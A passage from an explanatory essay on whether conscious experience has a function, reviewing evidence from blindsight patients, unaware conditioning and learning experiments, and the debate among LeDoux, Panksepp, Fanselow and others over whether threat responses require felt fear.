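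Comparing many species can show which traits tend to go with experience. Elaborate sense organs, large brains and high mobility seem to occur with other signs of experience. The more often such traits appear together, in living animals and in fossils, the less likely the link is an accident of one lineage.

Cases where experience evolved independently could reveal the most about its function. If two species are conscious and their last common ancestor was not, experience evolved at least twice. De Weerd and Dung say that if it also does the same thing in both species, this is tentative evidence that it always does that thing, and each further case would strengthen the evidence.

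If experience had evolved repeatedly, it would be unlikely to be an accident, but it could still be a byproduct. If hearts had evolved ten times, for example, all ten might make a thumping sound, even though the sound does not help pump blood.

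## What people and animals can do without awareness

Experiments on people offer a more direct test of whether experience does anything. If people can do a task equally well with and without awareness of a stimulus, they don't need to experience the stimulus to do it. If they can do it only when they are aware of the stimulus, experience may make the difference, though other explanations are possible.

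Researchers usually judge awareness by asking people what they perceived. People who say they saw nothing lack access to what was there, at least for reporting it, and researchers tend to conclude that they didn't experience it either. This could be a mistake, because if Block is right about the pneumatic drill, people can consciously hear a noise for some time before they can report it.

### Helen, DB and TN

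Blindsight is the most famous example of perception without awareness. According to Scientific American's *Uncanny Sight in the Blind*, doctors described similar cases in soldiers injured in the First World War, but systematic research began fifty years later with monkeys.

The psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz removed the primary visual cortex of a monkey called Helen, and a year later she still seemed completely blind. His student Humphrey knew that an older pathway from her eyes to her midbrain was intact, so he sat with her and gave her treats whenever she tried to use her eyes. In the first few hours she learned to take bits of apple from his hand, and by the end of the week she could touch a small light when it flashed. After seven years she could run around an arena without bumping into things and find peanuts on the floor. But when something frightened her, she stumbled about as if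 she were in the dark, and Humphrey suspected that she didn't believe she could see.

Helen couldn't say what she saw, so Weiskrantz turned to a man known as DB, who had lost half of his field of vision after surgeons removed a growth from one side of his brain. DB said he saw nothing there, and he protested when Weiskrantz asked him to guess. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes the tests. When DB tried to move his eyes to where a light had flashed, he showed only a slight tendency to look in the right place, but he was much more accurate when he pointed, especially if the light was large. He could also guess well above chance whether a shape was an X or an O and whether a line was horizontal or vertical. His success astonished him, and Humphrey says DB did not feel that the ability was his own.

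DB had an intact visual cortex on the other side, which might have helped him. Another patient, TN, did not have this possible advantage, because two strokes had destroyed his primary visual cortex on both sides. In 2008, the neuropsychologist Bea de Gelder and her colleagues told TN that a corridor was empty and that he could walk down it without his cane, but it was full of obstacles. According to Hanover College, he reluctantly agreed, and a researcher followed in case he stumbled. He got through, as The Scientist reported in *Blind man aces obstacle course*.

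De Gelder, Humphrey and Pegna (2024), in *On the bright side of blindsight*, later observed TN in more natural conditions. He could detect coloured objects, particularly red ones, slowly and with effort, but he reported full awareness of the colour. Humphrey adds that TN said he had no visual sensations anywhere, but commented unprompted on what he perceived. BPS Research Digest reports that the team wants to re-examine other people with blindsight, because formal tests may miss abilities like these.

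### Does TN disown his sight?

Humphrey's theory that felt sensations give animals a self relies on blindsight patients like DB, who detect things by sight but deny that the perception is their own. The theory predicts that TN, who also says he has no visual sensations, would do the same, but he talks about what he perceives.

Humphrey thinks the difference is that DB can still see normally on one side, which may dominate his mind and stop him from noticing that he also has access to what is on his blind side. TN has no normal vision to interfere, and neither did Helen. When Humphrey went back to his old films of Helen, he noticed her hesitating. In one, she stops at an obstacle and leans left, then right, before going round it to the left. He now thinks she had access to what she saw.

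This explanation is plausible, but it undermines his best evidence for the theory. If DB disowns what he detects because normal vision interferes, then his lack of sensations isn't the reason. TN seems to lack sensations completely and still treats what he perceives as his own.

Humphrey could reply that TN has a self because he still feels sounds, touches and pains, and that his visual perceptions can belong to this self too. That would explain why TN has a self, but not why DB would disown the kind of perceptions that TN accepts as his own. DB also felt sounds, touches and pains, and he had half of his sight as well.

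Alternatively, TN may experience colour. He reports full awareness of red, which may simply be seeing red, and when he denies having visual sensations he may only mean that this is nothing like the sight he lost. In that case he is not an example of perception without sensation, and Humphrey can't use him as a model for the minds of frogs.

If TN has no visual experience, he is quite close to Block's imaginary patient, who knows what is on his blind side without any prompting. TN would then have access without experience, so the two couldn't be the same thing. His case still wouldn't show that experience is useless, because he perceives much less than a sighted person and does so slowly. His slowness doesn't show that experience is useful either, because the strokes that took away his experience also destroyed a large part of his visual system.

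Other patients have some awareness too. *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing* describes eight people with blindness caused by brain damage. All eight sometimes saw or sensed something in their blind areas, and four did so on more than 10% of trials. One said "I could sense there was movement", and another was confident about a colour but not about the shape. Levesque and colleagues (2026) are studying a patient who gets non-visual "feelings" when some stimuli appear, to find the brain activity behind such reports. Weiskrantz had already described patients like these as having type II blindsight, to distinguish them from those who report no awareness at all.

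### Poor vision or no experience?

In *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021), the philosopher Ian Phillips argues that people with blindsight see consciously, but so poorly and strangely that they don't call it seeing. In his view, they deny seeing because they have set a very strict threshold for saying "yes".

Suppose a faint light flashes in one of two short intervals. The visual signal averages 0 without the light and 1.5 with it, and it varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. If a person says "I saw something" only when the signal is above 2.75, they will miss about 89% of the lights. But if they have to say which interval contained the light, they can pick the one with the stronger signal, and they will be right about 86% of the time. The same weak signal would explain both the denials and the good guesses, even if the person were conscious of it.

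Much of the evidence comes from a man called GY, who lost almost all of his left primary visual cortex after a traffic accident when he was eight. He says he used to walk into lamp-posts as a boy, yet he can sometimes tell which way things are moving on his blind side with almost perfect accuracy. Phillips cites measurements by Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey, who found that GY's threshold for saying "yes" was about two standard deviations stricter than a neutral one, as in the example above. When he had to choose between two intervals, his answers showed essentially no bias. For moving stimuli, this difference in threshold was enough to explain why he did badly on the yes/no test and well on the two-interval test.

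Weiskrantz objected that GY could do equally well on both sides and still report awareness only on his good side. Phillips replies that equal performance doesn't imply similar experience. A colour-blind driver can tell from the position of the lamp that a traffic light means stop, and may do so as reliably as someone who sees that it is red. GY may likewise see something on his blind side that helps him choose the right answer but doesn't look like the thing the experimenter is asking about.

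Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, doubt that a strict threshold for saying "yes" fully explains blindsight. In an experiment they cite, researchers showed GY weaker stimuli on his good side so that he was equally accurate on both sides. He reported awareness on 43% of trials on the good side and 3% on the blind side. If he had only been more cautious about his blind side, he should also have been less willing to bet money on his answers there, but he placed high bets just as often. Those bets matched his correct answers less well, so he knew he was doing well overall but was worse at telling which answers were right.

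Michel and Lau propose that the brain has two thresholds. One determines what a person says, and the other determines whether activity in the visual system produces any experience. As you read this, some of the nerve cells that respond to elephants may be firing at random, but you don't faintly see an elephant. In GY, the second threshold may be so high that a signal can guide his guesses without producing any experience. This fits Lau's theory that the brain sorts signals before they become conscious. But Michel and Lau accept that the standard measurements can't show which threshold has moved, so other evidence is needed.

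They also accept that some patients have some awareness, but argue that it is often too vague to explain what the patients can do. For example, *Lights from the Dark* reports that a woman called SL could judge the tilt of moving stripes better than chance, although she felt only that something had appeared. That feeling wouldn't help her judge the tilt.

Phillips can point to other evidence. In *Seeing without Seeing?*, Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) replicated the usual blindsight results in a patient called GR, but in a third experiment they found signs that GR was using poor conscious vision. In *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016) found that whether another patient, SL, seemed to be aware depended on how she was asked to report awareness. Phillips thinks this supports him. Michel and Lau reply that SL performed at chance in four of the five tasks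 and still reported awareness more than half of the time, so whatever she was aware of didn't help her with the tasks.

There are too few patients to settle the question. Michel and Lau note that GY also has a small injury in another part of his brain, whose effects are unknown. If Phillips is right, blindsight is not perception without experience, so it can't show that any task is possible without experience. If Michel and Lau are right, people can choose between shapes or directions of movement without experiencing them, at least when told what the choices are.

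### Learning that a tone predicts a puff of air

Researchers can also look for unaware learning in healthy people. If a tone starts just before a puff of air to the eye, people learn to blink when they hear the tone. In delay conditioning, the tone is still sounding when the puff arrives. In trace conditioning, which Ginsburg and Jablonka associate with consciousness, the tone stops, say, a second before the puff.

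Clark and Squire (1998), in *Classical Conditioning and Brain Systems*, compared delay and trace conditioning. They tested healthy volunteers and people with amnesia caused by damage to the hippocampus and nearby areas, then assessed how much each person had noticed about the timing of the stimuli. The people with amnesia learned normally in delay conditioning but failed in trace conditioning. The healthy volunteers learned in delay conditioning whether or not they had noticed the pattern, but only those who had noticed it learned in trace conditioning. The groups were small. One set of results included four people with amnesia for each procedure and at most seven volunteers in each aware or unaware group.

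Clark and Squire concluded that trace conditioning requires conscious knowledge and suggested using it to study awareness in animals. If they are right, an antelope that learns to associate a bird's alarm call with a lion appearing several seconds later may be aware of the connection.

But the volunteers who failed to learn could still hear the tone. They just didn't know how it was related to the puff, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone has to experience a sound to learn from it. The learning might also have come before the knowledge, since people who find themselves blinking just before each puff have a good chance of noticing the pattern.

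Even the result for delay conditioning is in doubt. *Awareness is necessary for differential trace and delay eyeblink conditioning in humans* reports two experiments that used the procedure of Clark and Squire's group. In both kinds of conditioning, only people who had noticed the pattern learned to respond differently to the stimulus that predicted the puff.

### Learning from hidden symbols

In other experiments, researchers flash a symbol between two patterned images, called masks, so that people see the masks but not the symbol. *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain* (Pessiglione and colleagues, 2008) reported that people could learn from rewards and punishments how to respond to these hidden symbols, even though they couldn't tell the symbols apart. This is instrumental learning, in which the result depends on what the learner does. *Attention is necessary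 for subliminal instrumental conditioning* (Mastropasqua and Turatto, 2015) found the effect only when people paid attention to the place where the symbol appeared.

Later experiments have mostly failed to find instrumental conditioning without awareness. *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans* (Skora, Yeomans and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments. The first was a more sensitive version of the 2008 task, with masked stimuli and money as the reward. The second used a more basic kind of reward and hid the stimuli by continuous flash suppression, in which changing patterns shown to one eye keep people from noticing what is shown to the other. This allowed the stimulus, response and reward to overlap in time, which should have made learning easier. Both experiments produced positive evidence that people had learned nothing, which is stronger than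 failing to find an effect. FORRT, which tracks replications, also lists a failed replication from 2023.

Skora, Scott and Jocham (2024), in *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding*, tested whether people could use what they had learned consciously when the symbols were later hidden. They recruited 38 people. On each trial a symbol appeared, and the person could press a key to approach it or do nothing to avoid it. Approaching one symbol won a token and approaching the other lost one, while avoiding them had the opposite results. Each person did 70 learning trials with symbols in plain view and 70 with a different pair hidden by masks. After each set, they did another 70 trials with the same symbols, always hidden.

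The researchers adjusted the display time for each person until that person said they were only guessing whether the symbol was symmetrical. They also discarded any hidden trial in which someone judged the symmetry correctly and with any confidence, even a hunch.

The researchers measured learning with d′, which is 0 when people respond in the same way to the good and the bad symbol. With visible symbols it averaged 2.90, which corresponds to about 93% correct for someone with no general preference for approaching or avoiding. With hidden symbols it was 0.03. The researchers also hid symbols that people had already learned about in plain view. In that test d′ was −0.26, which was not reliably different from zero, so there was no clear evidence that people could use what they had learned when they couldn't see the symbols.

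Habits might seem more likely to work without awareness, since people often act on them without thinking. Höhmann, Jocham and Skora (2025), in *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception*, trained people over 400 trials to "take" or "pass" when they saw each of four symbols, which stood for ice creams. The researchers then changed which ice cream was valuable, so that the trained response became wrong for half of the symbols. After exclusions, 75 people remained. Their average scores were:

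| Correct response in the test | Visible symbols | Hidden symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Take, as in training | 86% | 46% |
| Take, after training to pass | 54% | 44% |
| Pass, as in training | 86% | 56% |
| Pass, after training to take | 67% | 56% |

With visible symbols, people did much worse when they had to go against their training, which shows that they had formed habits. With hidden symbols, the training made almost no difference. People passed slightly more often than they took, whatever the symbol was.

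People can act out of habit without thinking about it. A driver who brakes at a red light while talking to a passenger has still seen the light. The experiment suggests only that a light the driver couldn't see at all wouldn't have set off the habit.

In all these experiments, the researchers hid the symbol but not the reward. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, a review of research on fish pain and animal sentience, describes an experiment that came closer to hiding the reward. Former opioid addicts pressed a lever to get doses of morphine that they said were too small to feel. In other experiments, people gripped harder for larger rewards, although pictures of the rewards flashed too briefly for them to notice.

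The morphine experiment is some of the best evidence that an unfelt reward can motivate people. But Phillips's point about thresholds applies too, because the addicts may have felt a pleasure too slight to mention. The review also notes that the people in these experiments had instructions. Nobody knows whether they would have learned what to do from unnoticed rewards alone.

### Combining hidden information

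Workspace theorists think consciousness lets an animal combine information in new ways, so it would be a problem for them if people could do this without awareness. In 2011, Liad Mudrik and colleagues reported that people could. They used continuous flash suppression to hide pictures of scenes, some with an object that didn't belong, such as a chessboard going into an oven. People became aware of the odd scenes sooner than the normal ones. This suggested that the brain had related the object to its surroundings before the person was aware of either.

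Pieter Moors and colleagues failed to replicate this result in 2016. In another experiment, a masked scene containing an odd object appeared to slow people's responses to a visible picture, which still seemed to support unconscious integration. But Natalie Biderman and Mudrik reported in 2018 that this finding didn't replicate either. They did find that people took longer to process odd scenes they saw briefly but consciously, even if they didn't notice what was odd. An oddity can therefore affect people who don't notice it, but there is no good evidence that this happens when they aren't conscious of the scene at all.

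Other claims have held up better. *Subliminally and Supraliminally Acquired Long-Term Memories Jointly Bias Delayed Decisions* reports that hidden pairs of faces and occupations influenced people's later decisions. Nobody noticed any faces or words between the masks. On awareness tests, people were right about the faces 50.2% of the time and the occupations 49.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In earlier experiments of this kind, the hidden pairs had improved people's decisions by only about 4 to 6 percentage points over chance. If the effect is real, the brain can store a new combination without awareness, but a very small amount of awareness that the tests missed could also produce an effect of that size.

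### Weak signals

A mask removes awareness of a symbol, but it also cuts short the activity that the symbol causes in the visual system, which leaves the brain with a weaker signal. People may fail to learn about masked symbols because the signal is weak, and their lack of awareness may be another result of that weakness.

The way researchers select trials can make this problem worse. Skora and colleagues discarded the trials in which people judged a symbol correctly and with confidence. This removed trials in which people were aware, but probably also those with the strongest signals. The researchers point out that people in another experiment learned simple links between sights and sounds when similar masks hid the pictures, so masked stimuli can be strong enough for some learning. These stimuli may still be too weak for the harder task of choosing an action.

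Researchers made GY, a man with blindsight, equally accurate with and without awareness by showing him weaker stimuli on his good side. He was still worse at telling his right answers from his wrong ones on his blind side, which weak signals don't easily explain. An antelope with the same problem might detect lions as well as before but be less able to tell when it was right.

Lau and Richard Passingham tried something similar with healthy people in 2006. They flashed a square or a diamond, followed by a mask either 33 or 104 milliseconds later. People identified the shape equally well at both delays, but at the shorter delay they were less likely to say they had seen it. Phillips objects that at the shorter delay the shape and the mask blend into a single picture, and that people could work out the shape from the blend but were understandably reluctant to say they had seen the shape itself.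 So even when accuracy is equal, awareness may not be the only difference.

### Cues that have opposite effects

Another solution is to find a task in which people do the opposite of what they do when they are aware. A weak signal would normally produce a smaller version of the same effect, so a reversal needs a different explanation. This approach also works with animals, because they don't have to report anything.

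Moti Ben-Haim and colleagues tested people and rhesus monkeys in 2021. A cue appeared on one side of a screen to signal that a target would appear on the other. People learned to expect the target on the opposite side when the cue was easy to see, but a barely visible cue drew them towards the wrong side. The monkeys showed the same reversal. The researchers concluded that monkeys, like people, process some things consciously and others unconsciously.

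GY's blindsight seems to cause a similar problem. In one experiment, he had to say where a striped patch had *not* appeared. As the stripes became clearer, he got better at this on his good side but made more mistakes on his blind side. There, with the clearest stripes, he wrongly chose the patch's actual location 62% of the time. When he had to say where the patch *had* appeared, he chose that location 64% of the time, so the instruction to do the opposite made almost no difference. Phillips has an explanation that doesn't require unconscious vision. GY may have followed his usual hunch unless he was sure he had seen the patch, and his threshold for being sure was so strict that he hardly ever was.

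The monkeys' reversal is better evidence than a simple failure to respond to weak cues, but a weak signal could still explain it if two processes are involved. Suppose any cue attracts a monkey's gaze with a strength of 1, and a learned rule pushes the gaze the other way with a strength of 3, but only when the cue is strong enough for the rule to apply. The gaze will then be pulled towards a faint cue with a strength of 1 and pushed away from a clear one with a strength of 2. The monkey needs two processes to behave this way, but neither has to be felt.

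In people, the process that follows the rule seems to accompany awareness, since they can report the clear cues but not the faint ones. Monkeys are close relatives with similar visual systems, so it is reasonable to think the same is true of them. Cabral-Calderin and colleagues make this kind of inference explicit by proposing that access builds on experience, so that evidence of access in an animal can count as evidence of experience. This is a working assumption, and TN may be an exception.

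### Does awareness do the work?

Even if better experiments rule out weak signals as the explanation, and people still can't learn to choose an action without being aware of the stimulus, experience might not be what makes the learning possible. Something else might cause both the experience and the learning, just as a nearby storm causes both audible thunder and heavier rain.

Skora and colleagues suggest what might prevent both awareness and learning when a symbol is masked. To learn which action to choose, a person has to recognise the symbol, recall its value and select a response, and these steps involve distant parts of the brain. A masked symbol may cause activity in the visual cortex that never spreads to the areas that store its value. If awareness also depends on this spread, people will fail to learn whenever they are unaware of the symbol, even if experience itself contributes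 nothing to learning.

Workspace theorists who think that experience is this spread of information would say that experience causes whatever the spread causes. Someone like Huxley would say that the spread also produces experience, which has no effects of its own. Both views would predict all of Skora's results. To decide between them, researchers would need to find people in whom information spreads normally without any experience, and the two sides would probably disagree about whether anyone fit that description, as they already do about TN.

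## Responding to a threat without feeling or recognising fear

In most experiments on awareness, people fail to notice a stimulus. Fear raises a different problem, because an antelope might see a lion perfectly well and still not feel afraid of it. Its threat response, the behavioural and bodily reaction to danger, might occur without any feeling. People sometimes call such an animal "afraid without knowing it", but the phrase runs together three claims:

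- The antelope freezes but feels nothing.
- The antelope freezes and has a feeling, but doesn't recognise the feeling as its own fear.
- The antelope freezes, feels afraid and recognises the feeling, but the feeling isn't what made it freeze.

The claims have different consequences for why experience evolved. If antelopes feel nothing, selection can't have favoured felt fear for its effects in antelopes. An unrecognised feeling could still be useful, since thirst could make an antelope drink even if it never thinks "I am thirsty". If felt fear doesn't make the antelope freeze, it either helps the animal in some other way or does nothing.

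### LeDoux's parallel circuits

LeDoux has spent decades studying how rats learn about danger. In the standard procedure, which he describes in Nautilus' *Feelings*, a rat hears a tone and gets a shock to its feet. After a few repetitions, the tone alone makes the rat freeze and changes its heart rate and blood pressure. The amygdala, a structure deep in each side of the brain, receives signals about the tone and the shock, stores the link between them and uses it to control the response. Most researchers call this fear conditioning. LeDoux now prefers "threat conditioning", because the rat has clearly learned to respond to a threat but may or may not feel anything.

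He thinks that the circuits for freezing and heart rate run in parallel with those for felt fear. The sight of a lion would activate both sets in the antelope, and the first could make it freeze whether or not the second made it feel afraid. This mainly means that felt fear doesn't cause the response. But if the circuits are separate, an animal could also have the first set without the second, and would then respond to a threat without feeling fear.

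He argues that threat responses probably evolved long before feelings did, because every organism has to detect danger, including the bacteria in our intestines. He also cites experiments in which people see a threatening picture too briefly to notice it. Their amygdalas become active and their bodies react, but they don't report any particular feeling. As with blindsight, this evidence depends on what people say, and they might not think a very slight feeling is worth reporting.

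People may also be wrong about why they respond. As a student, LeDoux worked with Michael Gazzaniga on patients whose surgeons had cut the connections between the two halves of the brain to control epilepsy. Usually only the left half can produce speech. When the researchers showed the right half an instruction to wave, the patient waved. Asked why, he said he thought he had seen a friend through the window. His left half had no access to the instruction, so he gave a plausible reason instead. Someone who says "I ran because I was afraid" might also be making up a reason afterwards. The example shows that people can make this mistake, but not that they usually do.

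LeDoux doesn't think the two sets of circuits are completely independent. A threat changes the state of the whole body and suppresses other needs, such as thirst. He thinks a person feels afraid when information about this state reaches working memory, which briefly holds information in mind. In his view, threat circuits therefore contribute to fear but can't produce it alone.

### Which mammals might feel fear?

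LeDoux uses Tulving's three kinds of consciousness to speculate about what different mammals feel. He links autonoetic consciousness to the very front of the brain. He suggests that anoetic consciousness may depend on areas near the middle that all mammals have, and noetic consciousness on areas at the sides that expanded in primates.

| Kind | What it involves | Mammals that may have it | Possible advantage |
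|---|---|---|---|
| Anoetic | Vague feelings, such as familiarity or rightness | All mammals | More flexible ways to find food, avoid danger and choose mates |
| Noetic | Awareness of facts and objects | Primates | Using knowledge to predict the results of actions |
| Autonoetic | Awareness of oneself as having a past and a future | Humans and perhaps other great apes | Imagining what might happen to oneself |

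By this scheme, an antelope might feel uneasy at the waterhole without knowing that it was afraid. LeDoux thinks anoetic feelings include an unspoken sense that one's body and mind are one's own, but not explicit thoughts about oneself. He therefore allows that all mammals may feel fear without recognising it, though he denies that freezing is evidence that they do.

It is debatable whether anyone can have a feeling they don't recognise. Suppose you snap at a friend on the morning of an exam and realise only later that you were nervous. You may have felt nervous all along without recognising the feeling. Or you may have felt nothing while your body was tense, and worked out afterwards why you snapped. As with Block's pneumatic drill, you can't easily tell which from memory.

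A paper by LeDoux and the philosopher Richard Brown presents a theory that, like Rosenthal's, requires a higher-order representation, so a fear that the brain didn't represent at all wouldn't be felt. The blog Conscious Entities objects that "aware" is ambiguous, because a state can make you aware of a lion without your being aware of the state. If this is right, an animal could feel fear without any higher-order representation, and so without recognising it.

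The same blog raises the evolutionary objection that fear seems to do nothing if the threat makes the antelope run and the fear arises separately. LeDoux and Brown answer that fear can affect what happens later. It can help a person make decisions and imagine how a future situation would feel, and it can make the threat circuits more or less active. So even if fear arises too late to make the antelope freeze, it might lead the animal to choose another bank the next day.

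That is a good answer to Dennett's question "Then what happens?", but an unfelt process might do the same job. LeDoux's own view strengthens this worry. Lundh (2026) reviews LeDoux's latest book in *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human* and points out that LeDoux allows planning, deliberation and even conversation to go on unconsciously. Lundh asks what then requires consciousness. LeDoux suggests that we need it when something disturbs the usual flow, such as an unexpected turn in a conversation. Lundh objects that we are already having experiences when the surprise comes, and that it only changes what they are about.

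### Panksepp, Fanselow and Adolphs

The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp thought the circuits that control threat responses also produce a basic feeling of fear. Weak electrical stimulation of a pathway between the amygdala and the midbrain makes a rat freeze, and stronger stimulation makes it flee. Rats also learn to turn the current off. Some people reported terror when surgeons stimulated a similar part of their midbrain. According to LeDoux, Panksepp and Marie Vandekerckhove argued that circuits below the cortex are enough for anoetic feelings. LeDoux thinks the cortex has to represent what those circuits are doing before such feelings can occur.

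The reports of terror are impressive, but they came from people with a working cortex, which the stimulation could also have affected. The rats' behaviour is also inconclusive, because an unfelt signal could be enough for a rat to learn to turn the current off. Even if Panksepp was right, the feeling might not cause the freezing, since one circuit could produce both. His view conflicts mainly with the claim that mammals respond to threats without feeling anything.

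Michael Fanselow's disagreement with LeDoux began over the treatment of anxiety. In *Using Neuroscience to Help Understand Fear and Anxiety* (2016), LeDoux and the psychiatrist Daniel Pine observed that research on threats had not led to much better treatments. They thought one reason was that researchers had equated the response to a threat with the feeling of fear. A drug that makes a rat freeze less might not make a person feel less afraid.

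Fanselow and Zachary Pennington replied in a letter, *The Danger of LeDoux and Pine’s Two-System Framework for Fear*, that this approach would undo progress. In a longer paper, *A return to the psychiatric dark ages with a two-system framework*, they argued that the brain has one central fear generator, which produces the behaviour, the bodily changes and the feeling. If so, freezing is good evidence of fear in any animal that has the whole system. But rats might have the parts that produce freezing without whatever makes people feel fear, so the theory doesn't show which animals feel it.

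The neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs defines fear by its function, as a state that a threat causes and that makes an animal protect itself in flexible ways. This definition leaves open whether the animal feels anything. Adolphs and David Anderson proposed some signs of such a state. It should get stronger as the threat grows, last after the threat has gone, affect how the animal behaves in other situations, and have valence.

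Researchers who use the word this way can study fear in a fly without deciding whether flies have feelings. LeDoux thinks this use causes confusion, because most people use "fear" for a feeling. This part of the disagreement is about words, so Adolphs can say that fear makes an antelope freeze, and LeDoux can say that felt fear doesn't, without contradicting each other.

### Training the brain's response

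If one system produces both the response to a threat and the feeling of fear, a treatment that weakens one should normally weaken the other. In *Towards an unconscious neural reinforcement intervention for common fears*, Taschereau-Dumouchel, Cortese and colleagues (2018) tried to weaken people's bodily responses to animals such as snakes without the people knowing.

The 17 participants were each very afraid of at least two kinds of animal. A computer chose one of these animals as the target and another for comparison. It used other people's brain scans to estimate the pattern of activity the target would produce in each participant's visual system. Over five days, the participants lay in a scanner and tried to make a disc grow, because a bigger disc earned them more money. They didn't know that the disc grew whenever their brain activity resembled the pattern for the target animal. When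 asked at the end which of two animals had been the target, they were right 47% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

Before and after the training, the researchers showed participants pictures of both animals and measured how much the participants sweated and how strongly their amygdala responded. Both measures fell for the target animal and stayed about the same for the other one.

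In *A double-blind trial of decoded neurofeedback intervention for specific phobias*, Cushing, Lau and colleagues (2024) tried the training on people with at least two animal phobias and asked them how afraid the pictures made them. They had planned to include 30 people, but the pandemic left them with 18 for the main analysis. The amygdala's response to the target animal fell again, but reported fear did not. Among the 17 people with usable ratings, it averaged 3.63 before the training and 3.87 afterwards. Cushing and colleagues say that reported fear hadn't changed in the earlier experiment either.

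These experiments are some of the best evidence that the bodily response to a threat can change without a change in felt fear. The response fell while the fear stayed the same, which shouldn't happen if felt fear alone determined the response. But the participants still said they were afraid, so the experiments don't show that anyone can respond to a threat without feeling anything. The training may also have weakened an effect that fear normally has on the body.

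The second experiment's results are less clear than they first seem. The amygdala's response fell by 0.60 units for the target animal, but it also fell by 0.43 for the comparison animal, although the smaller fall could have been due to chance. The researchers couldn't test whether sweating changed, because the nine people with complete data hadn't reliably sweated more at the phobic animals to begin with. Cushing and colleagues add that pictures may not be frightening enough to reveal a change in fear. A test with a real spider would be more convincing.

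Taschereau-Dumouchel, Kawato and Lau (2019), in *Multivoxel pattern analysis reveals dissociations between subjective fear and its physiological correlates*, compared how much people said they feared 30 kinds of animal with how much each kind made them sweat. The animals that people said they feared more also tended to make them sweat more. The correlation was 0.43, so differences in reported fear account for about a fifth of the differences in sweating (0.43² ≈ 0.19). Amygdala activity was better at predicting sweating, while activity in some prefrontal areas was better at predicting reported fear.

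This fits LeDoux's view, but there was considerable overlap. In new participants, a computer trained to predict sweating from brain activity could also predict reported fear. People rated their fear before the scan, without seeing any pictures, so they may have been reporting beliefs about themselves, such as "I'm afraid of snakes", rather than what they felt when a snake appeared.

### Panic without an amygdala

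A woman known as SM has a rare disease that destroyed much of the amygdala on both sides of her brain. She had not felt terror since she was a teenager. Researchers showed her snakes, spiders and horror films and took her to a haunted house, but found no sign of fear. She had also felt no fear when someone threatened her with a knife.

In 2013, Justin Feinstein and colleagues asked SM and two other women with similar damage to take one deep breath of air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which briefly makes people feel as if they are suffocating. All three panicked. The University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (2013) reports that their hearts raced and that they gasped, became distressed and tried to tear off their masks. SM cried for help. Only three of 12 healthy participants panicked. If each patient had the same one-in-four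 chance of panicking, all three would panic in only about one in 64 experiments. The researchers suggest that the amygdala may normally restrain panic.

These women had both the response and the feeling, so they aren't examples of a threat response without fear. They show that people can feel intense fear without a working amygdala. Activity in the amygdala is therefore a poor substitute for asking people whether they are afraid, especially if LeDoux is right that it can also be active when they feel nothing.

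The patients' behaviour before the test gives Fanselow's view more support. Many of the healthy participants began to sweat, and their hearts sped up, as they waited to breathe the gas, but the patients showed no fear. A single fear generator would explain why the patients lacked both the bodily response and the feeling. LeDoux can explain this too, because the amygdala may pass information about outside threats to both sets of circuits. The panic itself began inside the body, and the researchers think the brainstem or the insula may have produced it. Panksepp would favour the brainstem and LeDoux the cortex, but the experiment doesn't show which is right.

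The patients called the experience panic, though they said the sensations were completely new to them. They could therefore recognise a feeling they hadn't had before, or at least not for decades. BPS Research Digest asks whether they felt fear the way other people do. It points out that SM uses words such as "fear" and "anxiety" appropriately, so she may understand the concept of fear well even though she rarely feels it. A rat with the same feeling might have no concept of fear to apply to it.

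In *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions*, Khalsa, Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues (2016) retested two of the women, identical twins known as BG and AM. They injected the twins with an adrenaline-like drug that makes the heart race and can make people feel short of breath. Both twins felt anxious, but only BG panicked. Four of 15 healthy people also panicked.

AM's heart sped up about as much as other people's, but she said she felt no shortness of breath, whereas every healthy participant felt some. This may be why she didn't panic. William James argued in 1884 that fear is the feeling of the body's reaction to danger, so the reaction causes the fear. AM's case fits this idea, because she seems to have felt less of her body's reaction and to have been less afraid. However, this is only one case, and the bodily changes were caused by a drug rather than a threat.

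### Learning what to fear without knowing it

LeDoux's account would be more convincing if people could learn a threat response unconsciously. Researchers have often tested this by showing people two pictures and giving them a shock after only one. If someone sweats more at the picture followed by a shock but can't say which picture that is, they seem to have learned the link without knowing it.

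In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for unaware fear conditioning*, Mertens and Engelhard (2020) found 41 suitable studies and judged that 39 had at least one methodological problem. They also found signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published, and they couldn't identify any conditions under which unaware learning reliably occurred. They concluded that there was no convincing evidence for unaware fear conditioning.

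The result may depend on which response researchers measure. Sevenster, Beckers and Kindt (2014), in *Fear conditioning of SCR but not the startle reflex requires conscious discrimination*, measured sweating and the startle reflex. The 16 people who knew which stimulus predicted the shock learned to sweat more at it, but the 18 who didn't know did not. People didn't need this knowledge to startle more strongly at that stimulus. Sweating may therefore partly reflect a conscious expectation, in which case jumping at a sudden noise may be a better example of an unconscious response.

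Other researchers still report learning without awareness. *Rapid Unconscious Acquisition of Conditioned Fear with Low-Spatial-Frequency but Emotionally Neutral Stimuli* (2023) found that people quickly learned to respond to blurred images paired with shocks, even though they couldn't consciously see the images. The effect soon faded when the shocks stopped. In *Fear learning and generalization in youth with early-stage transdiagnostic psychiatric symptoms* (2025), about 63% of participants knew which stimulus was dangerous. Those who didn't know still responded slightly differently to it. They may have learned unconsciously, or known more than they could put into words.

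These findings have little bearing on whether a threat response needs a feeling. In most of these experiments, unaware people didn't know what predicted the shock, but they might still have felt nervous. People might also need to know what predicts the shock to learn a response, even if they could later carry it out without feeling afraid. The lack of evidence for unaware learning weakens one argument for LeDoux's view, but it doesn't show that a feeling causes the response.

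### Ducks that go limp

An animal seized by a predator sometimes goes completely still and doesn't try to right itself, which biologists call tonic immobility. In *Tonic immobility and phenomenal consciousness in animals*, Woodruff (2025) says the simplest explanation is a reflex triggered by restraint and pressure on the body. The reflex could be useful because movement provokes predators to attack, and it doesn't require the prey to feel afraid or pretend to be dead.

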